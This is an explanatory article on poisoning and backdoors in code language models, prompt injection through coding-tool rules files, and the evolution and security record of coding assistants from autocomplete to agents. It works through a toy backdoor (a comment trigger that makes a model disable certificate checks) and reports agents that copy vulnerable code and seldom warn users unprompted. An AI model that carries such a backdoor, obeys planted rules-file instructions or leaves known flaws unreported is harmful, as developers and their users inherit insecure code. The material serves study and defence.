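# Poisoned training data in code models, and the development of AI coding assistants from autocomplete to agents

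## What code models learn from, and what counts as poisoning

An AI coding assistant is a program that writes or changes software for a developer. GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, made the idea popular, and tools such as Cursor and Claude Code followed. Each runs on a large language model that learned programming from a huge collection of code and text, much of it from places where anyone can publish. Data poisoning means deliberately adding material to that collection to change how the trained model behaves. For example, someone might publish a hundred small projects that all connect to servers in an unsafe way, hoping that an assistant will suggest the same unsafe code to developers who have never seen those projects.

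### How a model learns from code

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. After `for i in`, a model trained on a lot of Python gives a high probability to `range`. To write a whole function, a coding assistant picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, sometimes hundreds of times.

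Training uses real text, so the true next token is known. After the model makes its prediction, the training program adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the true token a little more probable. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token, so a probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.7. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the code is safe, or even on whether it runs. The model learns whatever patterns lower the penalty, including those that hold only in particular contexts, such as files with one company's header.

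The text a code model learns from is its training corpus. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) documents one in unusual detail. The team started with the latest main version of the GitHub repositories archived by Software Heritage, a non-profit that preserves public source code. A repository is a project's files together with their history. They added bug reports, notebooks, documentation and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project along with the reviewers' comments. The resulting corpus had more than 900 billion tokens, and the source code for the largest model alone included about 528 million files. Filters removed files with very long lines, blocks of encoded data or too few letters. The team also removed malicious code, but most of the rules concern a file's form, and a short, tidy program with one unsafe setting would pass those.

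Training datasets can also stay in use for years. *EngGPT2 (2026)*, an open model, was trained on part of the older StarCoder dataset, whose makers stopped processing removal requests for that version in February 2023. Any poisoned code left in it at that point can still reach new models.

Outsiders know far less about commercial corpora. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Anthropic names web crawling, third-party datasets and conversations from users who have opted in. In August 2026 AIAL, a research group in Ireland, counted 39 training summaries that AI companies had published under European Union law. According to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no company had said which specific websites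 it crawled. Neither someone who plants a page nor someone looking for planted pages can usually find out whether a particular page was included in the training data.

The first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, is next-token prediction over the whole corpus. It yields a base model, which continues text well but follows requests poorly. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to programmers' questions. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The scores for chat assistants have often come from human preferences. *daVinci-Dev (2026)* describes the dominant recipe for coding agents as fine-tuning on selected recordings of agents at work, followed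 by reinforcement learning from the results of running code.

Many developers now add a stage between the two, called midtraining. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's recipe for it. About 41% of the tokens came from 12.1 million pull requests, all from public GitHub repositories with at least ten stars (a star is roughly a user's bookmark). Whole repositories made up another 20%, recorded agent sessions 10%, and build logs about 1%. Midtraining raised one model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs, from 60.7% to 64.5% after identical fine-tuning. It also gives outsiders more ways to plant poisoned data. A repository's owner can merge his own pull requests, so the remaining obstacles are the ten-star minimum and the quality filters. In the recorded sessions, NVIDIA trained the model only on the agent's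 own turns, not on the tools' output, so a line planted in that output could influence the model only through the agent's reaction to it.

### Triggers, payloads and backdoors

Data poisoning means that somebody planted material in the training data to change a model, and the trained model did change. Not everyone uses the term this narrowly. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) says the term is underspecified. Some researchers mean only tampering with training data, while others include attackers who train a bad model themselves and hand it over.

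Suppose that 10,000 Python files in a corpus fetch data from a server, and that each explicitly sets an option called `verify`. `verify=True` makes the program check the server's certificate, which proves the server's identity, while `verify=False` skips that check, so the program could connect to an impostor. Ordinary programmers wrote 9,900 of the files, and 2% of those use `verify=False`. An attacker wrote the other 100, each of which opens with the comment `# Harbor sync client` and sets `verify=False`. Because `False` always follows that comment in this corpus, a model that has fitted the data well will nearly always suggest it there, but will still suggest it only about 2% of the time elsewhere.

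The comment is the trigger, the feature of the input that sets off the planted behaviour. The unsafe setting is the payload. A backdoor is the learned link between the two in a model that otherwise behaves normally. If 50 test prompts contain the comment and 45 of the completions switch the check off, the attack success rate is 90%. The poisoning rate is the planted share of the training data. It is 1% here because the example counts only files that contact servers. In a corpus of 528 million files, the same hundred planted files would make up about 0.00002%. Poisoning rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on which files are counted.

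Researchers have tested similar attacks. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection (2025)* gives the example of a phrase in a function's description that makes a model write code with certificate checks disabled. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring (2026)* defines the attack formally using two operations. *T* adds the trigger to an input *x*, and *r* turns the correct output *y* into the one the attacker wants. The attack works if the poisoned model *f* satisfies *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *r*(*y*) with high probability while performing about as well on clean inputs as an unpoisoned model. According to the same paper, a planted program can survive data cleaning only if it compiles, the trigger doesn't change what the program does, and the trigger is rare in natural code. A common trigger would activate for people who might investigate.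 A comment with an odd product name easily meets the last two conditions.

A backdoored model can behave almost normally when its trigger is absent. In one test in *Poison with Style (2026)*, the trigger was the formatting of the prompt. The poisoned model wrote vulnerable code 90.9% of the time with the trigger and 5.8% of the time without it, compared with 3.4% for the original model. A casual check could miss that 2.4-point difference, but it is a rise of about 70%, and a tester with the original model and enough samples might well notice it.

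The toy attack works only if somebody writes `Harbor sync client` in the victim's file. If Harbor is a real product, its customers will do so unprompted, and the attack will target them. Otherwise the attacker has to get the phrase in front of the model himself. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning (2026)* separately covers attacks that need no special phrase, in which an ordinary line such as `import requests` is enough to make the model produce the insecure code. These suit an attacker who does not care whom he hits, but they show the payload to far more people.

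Some attackers only want to make the model worse. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this availability poisoning and distinguishes it from targeted and backdoor attacks. In an early case described in the agency's 2025 guide to attacks on machine learning, researchers trained a spam filter on spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail, and it began to block legitimate mail. NIST (2025) notes that the usual performance measures tend to expose such attacks, and that a simple version, mislabeling training examples, may require altering a large share of the data. A code model that programs badly across the board would score lower on every benchmark its developer runs before release, while a backdoored model can still score normally.

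### Four borderline cases

A programmer might set `verify=False` to silence an error message, forget about it and publish the project on GitHub, where a crawler collects the file and a model learns from it. This may make the model worse, but the file is accidental bad data because nobody planted it. The Stack v2 holds over three billion files, so it can contain a lot of such data, and *Cracks in The Stack (2025)* studies the vulnerabilities and licensing problems in the dataset. A planted file can be identical to one published without malice, so calling unsafe code poisoning takes evidence about the author. Scanning the corpus can still show that the code is unsafe, and a filter can remove it whoever wrote it.

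According to Futurism, the project Poison Fountain publishes buggy code for crawlers to collect. Such code is planted and openly meant to damage models. Under the third part of the definition, it counts as successful poisoning only if a model got worse because of it. Until someone shows that, it is an attempt at availability poisoning, the general kind.

Prompt injection differs from data poisoning in that the attacker plants instructions in material the model reads while in use. One place to plant them is the text file of rules for the assistant that several coding tools let a project include. Lau and Guo (2025) report in *The Design Space of LLM-Based AI Coding Assistants* that Cursor, Windsurf and Claude Code insert such files into the model's prompt automatically. If an attacker writes "always switch off certificate checks" in one, the model may obey without any change to its weights.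 This works because, as NIST explains, language models do not receive data and instructions through separate channels. Deleting the file removes the instruction from new sessions, whereas a poisoned model retains the learned behavior wherever it runs. The same file may later end up in a training corpus, and if its author intended that and it changes the next model, it is also data poisoning.

People often confuse poisoned training data with false content that a model looks up while answering. Under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Bruce Schneier shared a journalist's account of publishing a made-up web page about reporters who excel at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating its claims in less than 24 hours. That is too fast for an ordinary training run, so the chatbots more likely looked the page up when the journalist asked.

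The last case is a tampered model that someone offers for download. The attacker may have fine-tuned it on planted examples or edited its weights directly. Both are model poisoning, and the resulting backdoor can work just like one from poisoned data. But the victim's own training data may contain no poisoned examples, so cleaning it would not help. NIST cites research in which backdoors in downloaded models survived further fine-tuning by their new owners.

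Adversarial examples, which resemble triggers, are inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that a model gets them wrong. For instance, an attacker might rename variables in a faulty program until an automatic bug-finder passes it. This exploits a weakness left by ordinary training, whereas a backdoor is a weakness the attacker put in the model.

### Three eras of tools

The ways an attacker can get in have shifted as the tools have changed. Lau and Guo, of the University of California San Diego, surveyed 90 assistants, 58 commercial and 32 academic, by reading papers and documentation, watching demonstrations and trying some of the tools. They grouped the assistants by features a user can see, using categories they admit are subjective, and set aside differences between the underlying models. Their dates are therefore a guide to changes in interfaces, and the discussion of poisoning below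 is based instead on how developers train the models.

In 2021 and 2022 the typical tool was autocomplete, which suggests code at the cursor. Public code was the obvious target for poisoning, and the trigger had to be in the lines around the cursor because the first Copilot passed only those to its model. Chat assistants became the typical tool in 2023 and 2024. They also learn from example answers, people's preferences and, at some companies, users' conversations, so poison could enter through a fine-tuning set or a conversation as well as a repository. From 2024 the tools moved towards agents, which edit files, run commands and use the results to choose their next step. Recorded sessions and build logs have since become training material, and agents also read rules files, documentation and search results as they work. Text planted in those sources can affect an agent immediately through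 prompt injection, and it may affect a later model if a recording of the session is used for training. The older routes remain open, since Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf now each offer autocomplete, chat and agents in one program.

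## Autocomplete: from static lists to GitHub Copilot

Code editors offered completion long before anyone used a language model for it. The older tools used static analysis. The editor worked out from the program's text what kind of object a variable held, then listed every operation the language allowed on it. The list came only from the language's rules and the library's definitions, so publishing bad code elsewhere could not change it. Later tools ranked suggestions by what other programmers had written, so bad code published elsewhere could affect what they suggested.

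### Ranking by likelihood

*Pythia* (Svyatkovskiy, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) shows the alphabetical list that an ordinary editor offers when a programmer types `x = torch.`, where `torch` is a Python library for machine learning. The list begins with `Argument`, `ArgumentSpec`, `Block` and `BoolType`. If the programmer wants `torch.ones`, which makes a grid filled with ones, scrolling to it can take longer than typing it. A tool can move the common choices to the top by counting what people write after `torch.`, and it can improve the order further by using the preceding code. In the paper's data, when a program had checked that a file exists and then deleted a file, the next file operation was a rename or a move 22% of the time, although the two libraries involved offer more than 30 operations.

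Ten years earlier, Bruch, Monperrus and Mezini had tried this in Eclipse, a popular Java editor (*Learning from Examples to Improve Code Completion Systems*, 2009). Eclipse's text box had more than 160 methods, the operations a program can call on an object. The completion list showed them all, although Eclipse's own source code typically called no more than five of them on a text box.

Their best system first recorded where a variable appeared and which methods the program had already called on it. It then searched example code for the variables in the most similar situation and counted the other methods those examples called. In the paper's illustration, a programmer has just created a text box while setting up a page, and three stored examples match. Two of them call `setText` and one calls `setFont`, so the tool gives `setText` a likelihood of 67% and `setFont` 33%. None calls `getText`,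 so it gets 0%. Three planted examples that call only `getText` would put it first, at 50%. But the examples came from Eclipse's source code, so an attacker would have had to get changes accepted into Eclipse.

To compare the methods, Bruch and colleagues hid half of the method calls in about 27,000 examples and had each system fill them in. Eclipse's alphabetical list contained every hidden call, but only 1% of its entries were right. Ranking by overall popularity found 49% of the hidden calls, and about a third of its suggestions were right. The system that searched for similar situations found 72%, and 82% of its suggestions were right. The examples and the tests came from the same codebase, which probably inflated the learned systems' scores, but the gap between the popularity ranking and the context-based system is large. A backdoor also needs context. A pure popularity ranking gives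 the same answer everywhere, so an attacker can bias it but can't tie the payload to one company's files.

### From method names to whole lines

Microsoft put learned completion into a widely available product with Pythia, a neural network that read up to 1,000 tokens of code before the cursor and ranked the methods that could come next. It shipped as part of IntelliCode, an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. Microsoft trained it on 15.8 million method calls from 2,700 of the most-starred Python projects on GitHub, and the right method was among its top five suggestions 92% of the time. Pythia ranked only existing methods, so it couldn't generate new unsafe code, but it could rank an unsafe method first, and researchers later poisoned it to make suggestions of this kind.

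Deep TabNine, released in July 2019, dropped the restriction to method names. According to Synced (2019), it was built on OpenAI's GPT-2 language model and could infer function names and parameters from plain English descriptions. Its makers, quoted in Dice's *TabNine Wants to Use Machine Learning to Speed Your Coding* (2019), explained that they trained it on about two million GitHub files to predict the next token. Later code models use the same method. A tool trained this way can suggest anything that appears in code, including constants, comments and settings.

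It can also suggest things that people published by mistake. *IntelliCode Compose* (Svyatkovskiy, Deng and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a TabNine completion that exposed irrelevant and potentially sensitive data. The paper describes Microsoft's next system, a GPT-2 variant that could complete an entire line. Microsoft trained it on 1.2 billion lines of Python, C#, JavaScript and TypeScript from more than 52,000 top-starred projects. To keep secrets out of the suggestions, Microsoft replaced all comments with placeholders, along with all but the most frequent numbers and pieces of quoted text, both in training and in use. This would also have blocked a trigger like the comment `# Harbor sync client`, since the model would have seen only a placeholder. But function and variable names were left in place and could still have contained a trigger.

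The paper measured success by how similar the suggested text was to what the programmer actually wrote, and reported an average similarity of 86.7%. Similarity is a reasonable measure of saved typing but a poor measure of whether the code works, because a line that is 95% similar may still crash or switch off a security check.

### Codex and the HumanEval test

OpenAI's Codex was much larger, and its developers tested it by running the code it wrote. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) further trained GPT-3 models of up to 12 billion weights on Python. In May 2020 they collected 179 GB of unique Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories. Filters removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, which left 159 GB. Microsoft had picked top-starred projects for both of its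 datasets, but the Codex paper mentions no such requirement, so projects without any stars could apparently be included.

Starting from GPT-3 made training faster but, to the researchers' surprise, did not improve the final result compared with training from scratch. They suggest the code dataset may have been so large that the earlier training stopped mattering.

The team tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems they wrote by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many existing ones. Each problem consists of a function's name and inputs, a description in English, and an average of 7.7 automatic tests. The model writes the body of the function, and the answer counts only if it passes every test. One of the easy problems asks for a list with every number increased by one, and Codex got it right in 90% of attempts. Another problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers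 in even positions, and Codex got it right in 17% of attempts.

The score, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Simply making *k* attempts at each problem gives a noisy answer, so the researchers generated *n* = 200 attempts, counted the number *c* that passed, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

averaged over all problems. C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*, so the fraction is the chance that every attempt in a random selection is wrong. With five attempts, two of them correct, and *k* = 2, there are ten possible pairs, three of which contain only wrong answers. Pass@2 is therefore 70%. A tempting shortcut is to take the 40% success rate and compute 1 − 0.6², but that gives 64%, and the paper shows that the shortcut is biased.

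The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 72.3% according to the paper's results table, or 70.2% according to its abstract. GPT-3 solved none. The largest free Tabnine model solved 2.6% with one attempt and 7.6% with 100, about the same as a Codex model one-thousandth the size of the largest. Further training on correct, self-contained functions raised Codex's scores to 37.7% with one attempt and 77.5% with 100.

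The results for 100 attempts apply only if something can pick out the correct one. HumanEval has tests for that, but an autocomplete tool usually doesn't. The best substitute the researchers found was to choose the attempt whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, which raised the further-trained model's score from 37.7% to 44.5%. If planted data has made an unsafe line more probable, this rule will favour attempts that contain it.

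Codex also had trouble with long descriptions. Each additional step in a chain of simple instructions cut its success rate by a factor of two to three. Codex continued a file in the style of the existing code, so when that code contained subtle bugs, it tended to write worse code than it was capable of, even if the prompt asked for correct code.

*A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists 69.5% as the best single-attempt score on HumanEval by late 2023, from an openly available model with 34 billion weights. Leading models have since solved nearly all of HumanEval, so it is no longer useful for comparing them. The problems have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on the answers. Developers now prefer tests on whole projects, such as SWE-bench Verified. HumanEval also does not test security, so a function can pass all its tests and still be unsafe.

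### From a keystroke to grey text

Microsoft's GitHub turned Codex into a product called Copilot. GitHub (2021) announced a technical preview on 29 June 2021, promising that Copilot would suggest whole lines and entire functions, with the best results in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Ruby and Go. Copilot used a production version of Codex that differed from the models in the paper. It went on general sale on 21 June 2022, when GitHub (2022) set the price at $10 a month or $100 a year and made it free for verified students and the maintainers of popular open-source projects. By then it worked in Visual Studio Code, Visual Studio 2022, Neovim and the JetBrains editors, according to *GitHub Copilot 'AI Pair Programmer' Now Generally Available at $10/Month* (Visual Studio Magazine, 2022).

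Copilot had competition from the start. *In-IDE Code Generation from Natural Language* (2021), which appeared about five months before Copilot's preview, lists IntelliCode, Codota and TabNine as AI completion tools. Codota had bought TabNine in 2019, according to Monperrus, who co-wrote the 2009 Eclipse work.

Several programs process the code before Copilot shows an inline suggestion, although the suggestion looks instantaneous. The main steps below follow GitHub (2023), a description from May of that year. Further details come from people who reverse-engineered the editor extension and from later documentation.

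1. The programmer types something and pauses. The extension waits briefly, so that it doesn't send a request for every letter, and checks whether it has a stored answer. Tencent Cloud Developer's *Reverse Engineering GitHub Copilot* found both mechanisms in the extension's code.
2. The extension collects context. It takes the text before and after the cursor, then searches the other files open in the editor for passages that resemble it. The resemblance score is the Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct items two passages share divided by the number they contain between them. If two passages contain ten different words in total and share six, they score 0.6.
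3. It ranks these pieces and assembles the most useful into a prompt. In 2023 the models that were fast enough for the job could handle about 6,000 characters, so most of a large project had to stay out.
4. The prompt goes through an intermediate server to the language model. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot user prompt process flow* also describes checks at this stage for hate speech and personal data.
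5. The model generates one or more completions, and filters discard some of them. One filter compares suggestions with public code. According to GitHub's current documentation, Copilot either blocks a match or shows it with a link to the source and any licence information, depending on the user's settings.
6. The editor shows a surviving suggestion in grey at the cursor. The programmer can press Tab to accept it, or keep typing and ignore it.

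The second step changed a good deal in Copilot's first two years. The original version used only the part of the current file before the cursor. In GitHub's trials, adding the other open files raised the rate at which users accepted suggestions by 5% in relative terms, and adding the text after the cursor raised it by 10%. GitHub's engineers also found that including the best available match helped even when the match was poor. An attacker with a backdoor in the model therefore no longer needs the trigger to be in the file the victim is editing. The trigger may enter the prompt from a vaguely similar file open in another tab.

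None of the filters described here checks whether a suggestion is safe. The public-code filter looks for copied code, so it might catch a long planted function that the model reproduces, but it would miss a planted habit that appears in new code. The last check is the programmer, who does reject most suggestions. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) summarises a trial at the software company ZoomInfo in which developers accepted about 33% of suggestions. But they may have rejected the others only because they were unhelpful, and a poisoned suggestion can be very helpful apart from one unsafe setting.

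### The dispute over training on public code

Many programmers objected to the training itself. Public code on GitHub is usually free to reuse, but most open-source licences set conditions, commonly that every copy must include the author's name and the licence text. In 2022 a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. They argued that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without those notices, and gave examples of "essentially verbatim" copies in their complaint.

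In May 2023, district judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of the claims listed in Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. After a later round of dismissals, three claims were left in the complaint: two for breach of contract and one under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids removing or altering copyright notices in certain circumstances. Tigar then dismissed the copyright claim too, and in September 2024 he allowed an immediate appeal on it. Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls this one of the first such appeals to involve AI.

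The appeals court ruled against the programmers on 16 September 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), Judge Miller wrote that Copilot creates new works that never had the notices, rather than removing notices from an existing copy. The judges accepted that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of injury to bring the claim. They declined to consider a second theory, about the models' input instead of their output, because the programmers had forfeited it. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) welcomed the result, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case.

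The appeal did not cover the two contract claims, so they can continue in the lower court. The ruling also did not settle whether training on public code infringes copyright, because none of the three remaining claims is an ordinary infringement claim. For now, the ruling gives AI companies no new reason to leave public repositories out of their training data.

The verbatim copies also matter for poisoning, because they suggest that one person's files, among tens of millions of repositories, can leave a recognisable trace in the model's output. The programmers in the lawsuit did not intend this, but someone could try to do it deliberately by publishing the same text many times.

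### How much time Copilot saved

Companies adopted Copilot largely because they expected it to save time. The best-known early evidence comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), a controlled trial by researchers at Microsoft, GitHub and MIT. In May and June 2022, they hired 95 professional programmers through the freelancing website Upwork and randomly assigned 45 of them to use Copilot and the rest to work without it. Both groups could search the web as usual.

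Participants had to write a small HTTP server in JavaScript, a program that receives a request for a web page and returns the page or an error code. It didn't have to handle real network traffic. The timer ran until their code passed 12 automatic tests, which they could read in advance. They earned $160 if they finished within half an hour and $20 if they took more than two and a half hours.

Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the other group 161, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 21% to 89%. Four people, all without Copilot, took more than 300 minutes, but the researchers say the result holds without them. The Copilot group was also seven percentage points more likely to finish, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants guessed that the tool brought a gain of about 35%.

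Random assignment makes it hard to attribute the difference in this task to anything but Copilot, but the task was unlike most paid programming. A toy web server is a standard exercise that appears many times in the GitHub code used to train models, and each participant started with a nearly empty project. Most paid programming means changing a large system that somebody else wrote, where much of the time goes into understanding the code and agreeing on the change. The trial also did not measure how easy the code was to maintain afterward. Peng's team note that they did not examine code quality, which could improve if Copilot writes better code than the programmer or suffer if the programmer pays less attention.

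Later workplace studies also found that developers worked faster with Copilot. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* also summarises a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank, in which the group with Copilot finished tasks 42.36% faster. At ZoomInfo, developers found the tool useful for routine code but less so for business-specific logic. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reviews several such studies and finds that they consistently link Copilot to higher productivity, though some measured productivity and others relied on people's reports of how productive they felt.

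## Insecure suggestions that nobody planted

Public code contains many security flaws. Training rewards a model for predicting that code whether or not it is safe, so the model learns the flaws too. It will write some insecure code even if no attacker has tampered with its training data.

This baseline matters to anyone looking for poison because planted insecurity shows up only as a rise above it. If an attacker raises the rate of insecure database code by ten percentage points from a clean rate of 2%, a tester needs about 100 samples from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. If the clean rate was 40%, the tester needs about 390 from each. The tester also needs access to the clean model, which customers of a commercial assistant don't have.

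### Copilot in 2021

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues published the first large measurement of insecure suggestions, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), within two months of Copilot's preview. They started from a list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, kept by the US non-profit MITRE. For each of the 18 weaknesses they could test, they wrote three unfinished programs in which a careless completion would create that weakness. They asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each and checked the results with GitHub's static analysis tool CodeQL, or by hand where CodeQL couldn't. Of the 1,084 usable programs, 44% were vulnerable, with a rate of 50% in C and 38% in Python. The full study also included 17 variants of one database task and 18 hardware-design tasks, which brought the total to 89 scenarios and 1,689 programs. About 40% of those programs were vulnerable.

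The researchers chose tasks that invite mistakes, so the 40% is not an estimate for Copilot's output as a whole. But they checked each program only for the weakness its task was designed to provoke, so some programs they counted as safe may have had other flaws. They did not check whether the code worked.

When asked to store passwords, Copilot often suggested MD5, a way of scrambling them that programmers once considered secure. In one scenario, 18 of 20 programs protected the password badly. Pearce and colleagues suggest that Copilot recommends such outdated methods because unmaintained public code still uses them. According to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), a 2023 replication found that the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25% in later versions.

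### What programmers did with the suggestions

An insecure suggestion does no harm if the programmer notices and fixes it. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) tested how people did in practice by giving 47 participants five short security-related tasks. Of these, 33 were randomly assigned an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, and the other 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the web.

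In one task, participants had to add a student's name to a database. Code that pastes a visitor's text straight into a database command is open to SQL injection, in which the visitor includes their own commands in the text. Of the participants with an assistant, 36% wrote code with this flaw, compared with 7% of those without one. Another task was to open files only if they were inside the folder `/safedir`. One participant accepted a suggestion that only checked whether the path began with `/safedir`. The path `/safedir/../passwords` passes that check, although the two dots lead out of the folder. In the assistant group, 12% solved this task securely, compared with 29% of the others.

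Participants with the assistant wrote less secure code than those without it on four of the five tasks, and the results on the fifth, in C, were mixed. On every task, though, the group with the assistant rated its own answers as more secure on average than the other group did.

The study was small, and about 85% of the participants were students. Once Perry and colleagues controlled for experience and security training, the overall effect just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and none of the effects on individual tasks passed their corrected thresholds. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* summarises a separate experiment on C code, in which people with an assistant produced only 10% more security bugs than people without one. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain and probably depends on the language and the task.

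### How secure AI-written code is now

Coding agents have become far better at writing code that works. Measurements of whether it is secure vary enormously.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities for *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They removed the code around each vulnerability, from a single function to thousands of lines, and asked an agent to write it again from a description that never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether it resisted attacks. Six leading agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that both worked and resisted the attacks for only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score.

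The agents did best on memory errors, with 34.3% of attempts both working and secure. Preventing these errors usually takes a small check next to the code being written. The agents almost never prevented leaks of private information (0.7%), which requires deciding what data a stranger may see. Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7% to 46.2%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1 points.

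In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code running Sonnet 5.5 did much better: its code both worked and was secure in 86.7% of attempts at 48 tasks. A general request for security raised this only to 87.9%, because the code became more secure but worked less often.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the gap between 25% and 87%. Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured vulnerabilities whose repairs touched many lines in large projects. The measured rate also depends on the attacks used to test the code. In *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), automatically written attacks exposed more insecure solutions than human-written attacks on the same tasks, and in 11 of 28 scenarios they tested for the same weakness more thoroughly. The rate depends, too, on which code is counted. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports exploitable vulnerabilities in more than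 70% of the agent-written code that worked, and excludes code that didn't.

Flaws of this kind also reach deployed applications. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited 200 live web applications written almost entirely by Claude Code or the app-building service Lovable. They found 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 91.0% of the applications had at least one. The audit covered only AI-built applications, so it can't show whether human programmers would have done better.

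Testers therefore have no standard rate of insecure code to compare a suspect model against. They have to run the same tasks and attacks, with the same prompts, on a clean version of that model.

### Flaws copied from the files in view

Some insecure code comes from the project the assistant is working on. Pearce and colleagues found in 2021 that 6 of Copilot's 25 programs for one database task were vulnerable. When they put a secure database function above the gap Copilot had to fill, none of 18 programs were vulnerable. When they put an insecure one there, 17 of 18 were. No other change to the prompt had nearly as large an effect.

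Copilot received only what its extension put in the prompt, whereas a coding agent chooses which files to read. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested whether agents copy flaws in the same way.

The first had 96 tasks, covering 24 web backends (the part of a web application that runs on the server) in four programming frameworks each. The agent worked in a folder that also held up to five finished applications, which the new backend didn't depend on and the prompt didn't mention. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each of these neighbours, and also ran every task with no neighbours. With insecure neighbours, the share of backends that worked and withstood attack fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points across three models. The drop was smallest for Claude Opus 5,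 at 2.1 points, and largest for GLM 5.3, at 4.5. Secure neighbours raised the share by an average of 4.4 points.

The second experiment used 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. The researchers cut out the code at the site of a known memory error and asked the agent to fill the gap. Similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure in one task of each pair than in the other. In a task from OpenSC, a smart-card program, GPT-5.6 Sol copied a length check when a similar file contained one and left it out when the file didn't. Across five models, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when the similar code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell the most, from 91.0% to 42.0%.

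The 3.4-point drop compares insecure neighbouring code with no neighbouring code, while the 35.4-point gap compares insecure neighbouring code with secure neighbouring code. The same comparison for backends gives a gap of 7.8 points. Sun and colleagues think the C and C++ gap is larger because an agent has to study the surrounding code to fill a hole in it. They also picked projects that contained similar code, and they counted a solution as a success if the project built and one known attack input no longer triggered the error, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other projects. But the task stayed the same within each pair and only the other code changed, so the experiment is good evidence that insecure surrounding code causes agents to write insecure code.

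Instructions changed the size of the effect but did not remove it. Telling agents to follow the project's style widened the C and C++ gap to 39–55 points, depending on the model. Warning them about copying bugs, or reminding them about security in general, left gaps of 11–32 points. Flaws that did not apply to the new task had little effect, which suggests that agents copy particular patterns rather than simply becoming careless around bad code.

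When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review the vulnerable C and C++ code they had just written, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. They rarely warned users without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions and Claude Opus 5 for 5.9%, while the other three models never did. Asked why they had written the code that way, the agents cited similar vulnerable code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of their answers. Asking for a review before accepting the code is therefore an easy precaution, though it would still miss about three flaws in ten.

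### Flaws remembered from training

An agent can also reproduce a flaw that is not in any of the files it reads. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the agents had no internet access, and the researchers had deleted the project's history and other copies of the missing code. Security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each agent and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often rebuilt the project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability, and that Claude Fable 5 produced the most word-for-word copies.

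Both kinds of copying can affect the same piece of code. Sun and colleagues could read the reasoning of only one model, GLM 5.3. In 64.0% of its C and C++ attempts, that reasoning mentioned remembering the project's original code. Insecure code elsewhere in the project still made the model's solutions worse.

A tester can tell whether an insecure suggestion comes from the project's files or from the model by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Correcting the files does not fix a flaw the model learned in training.

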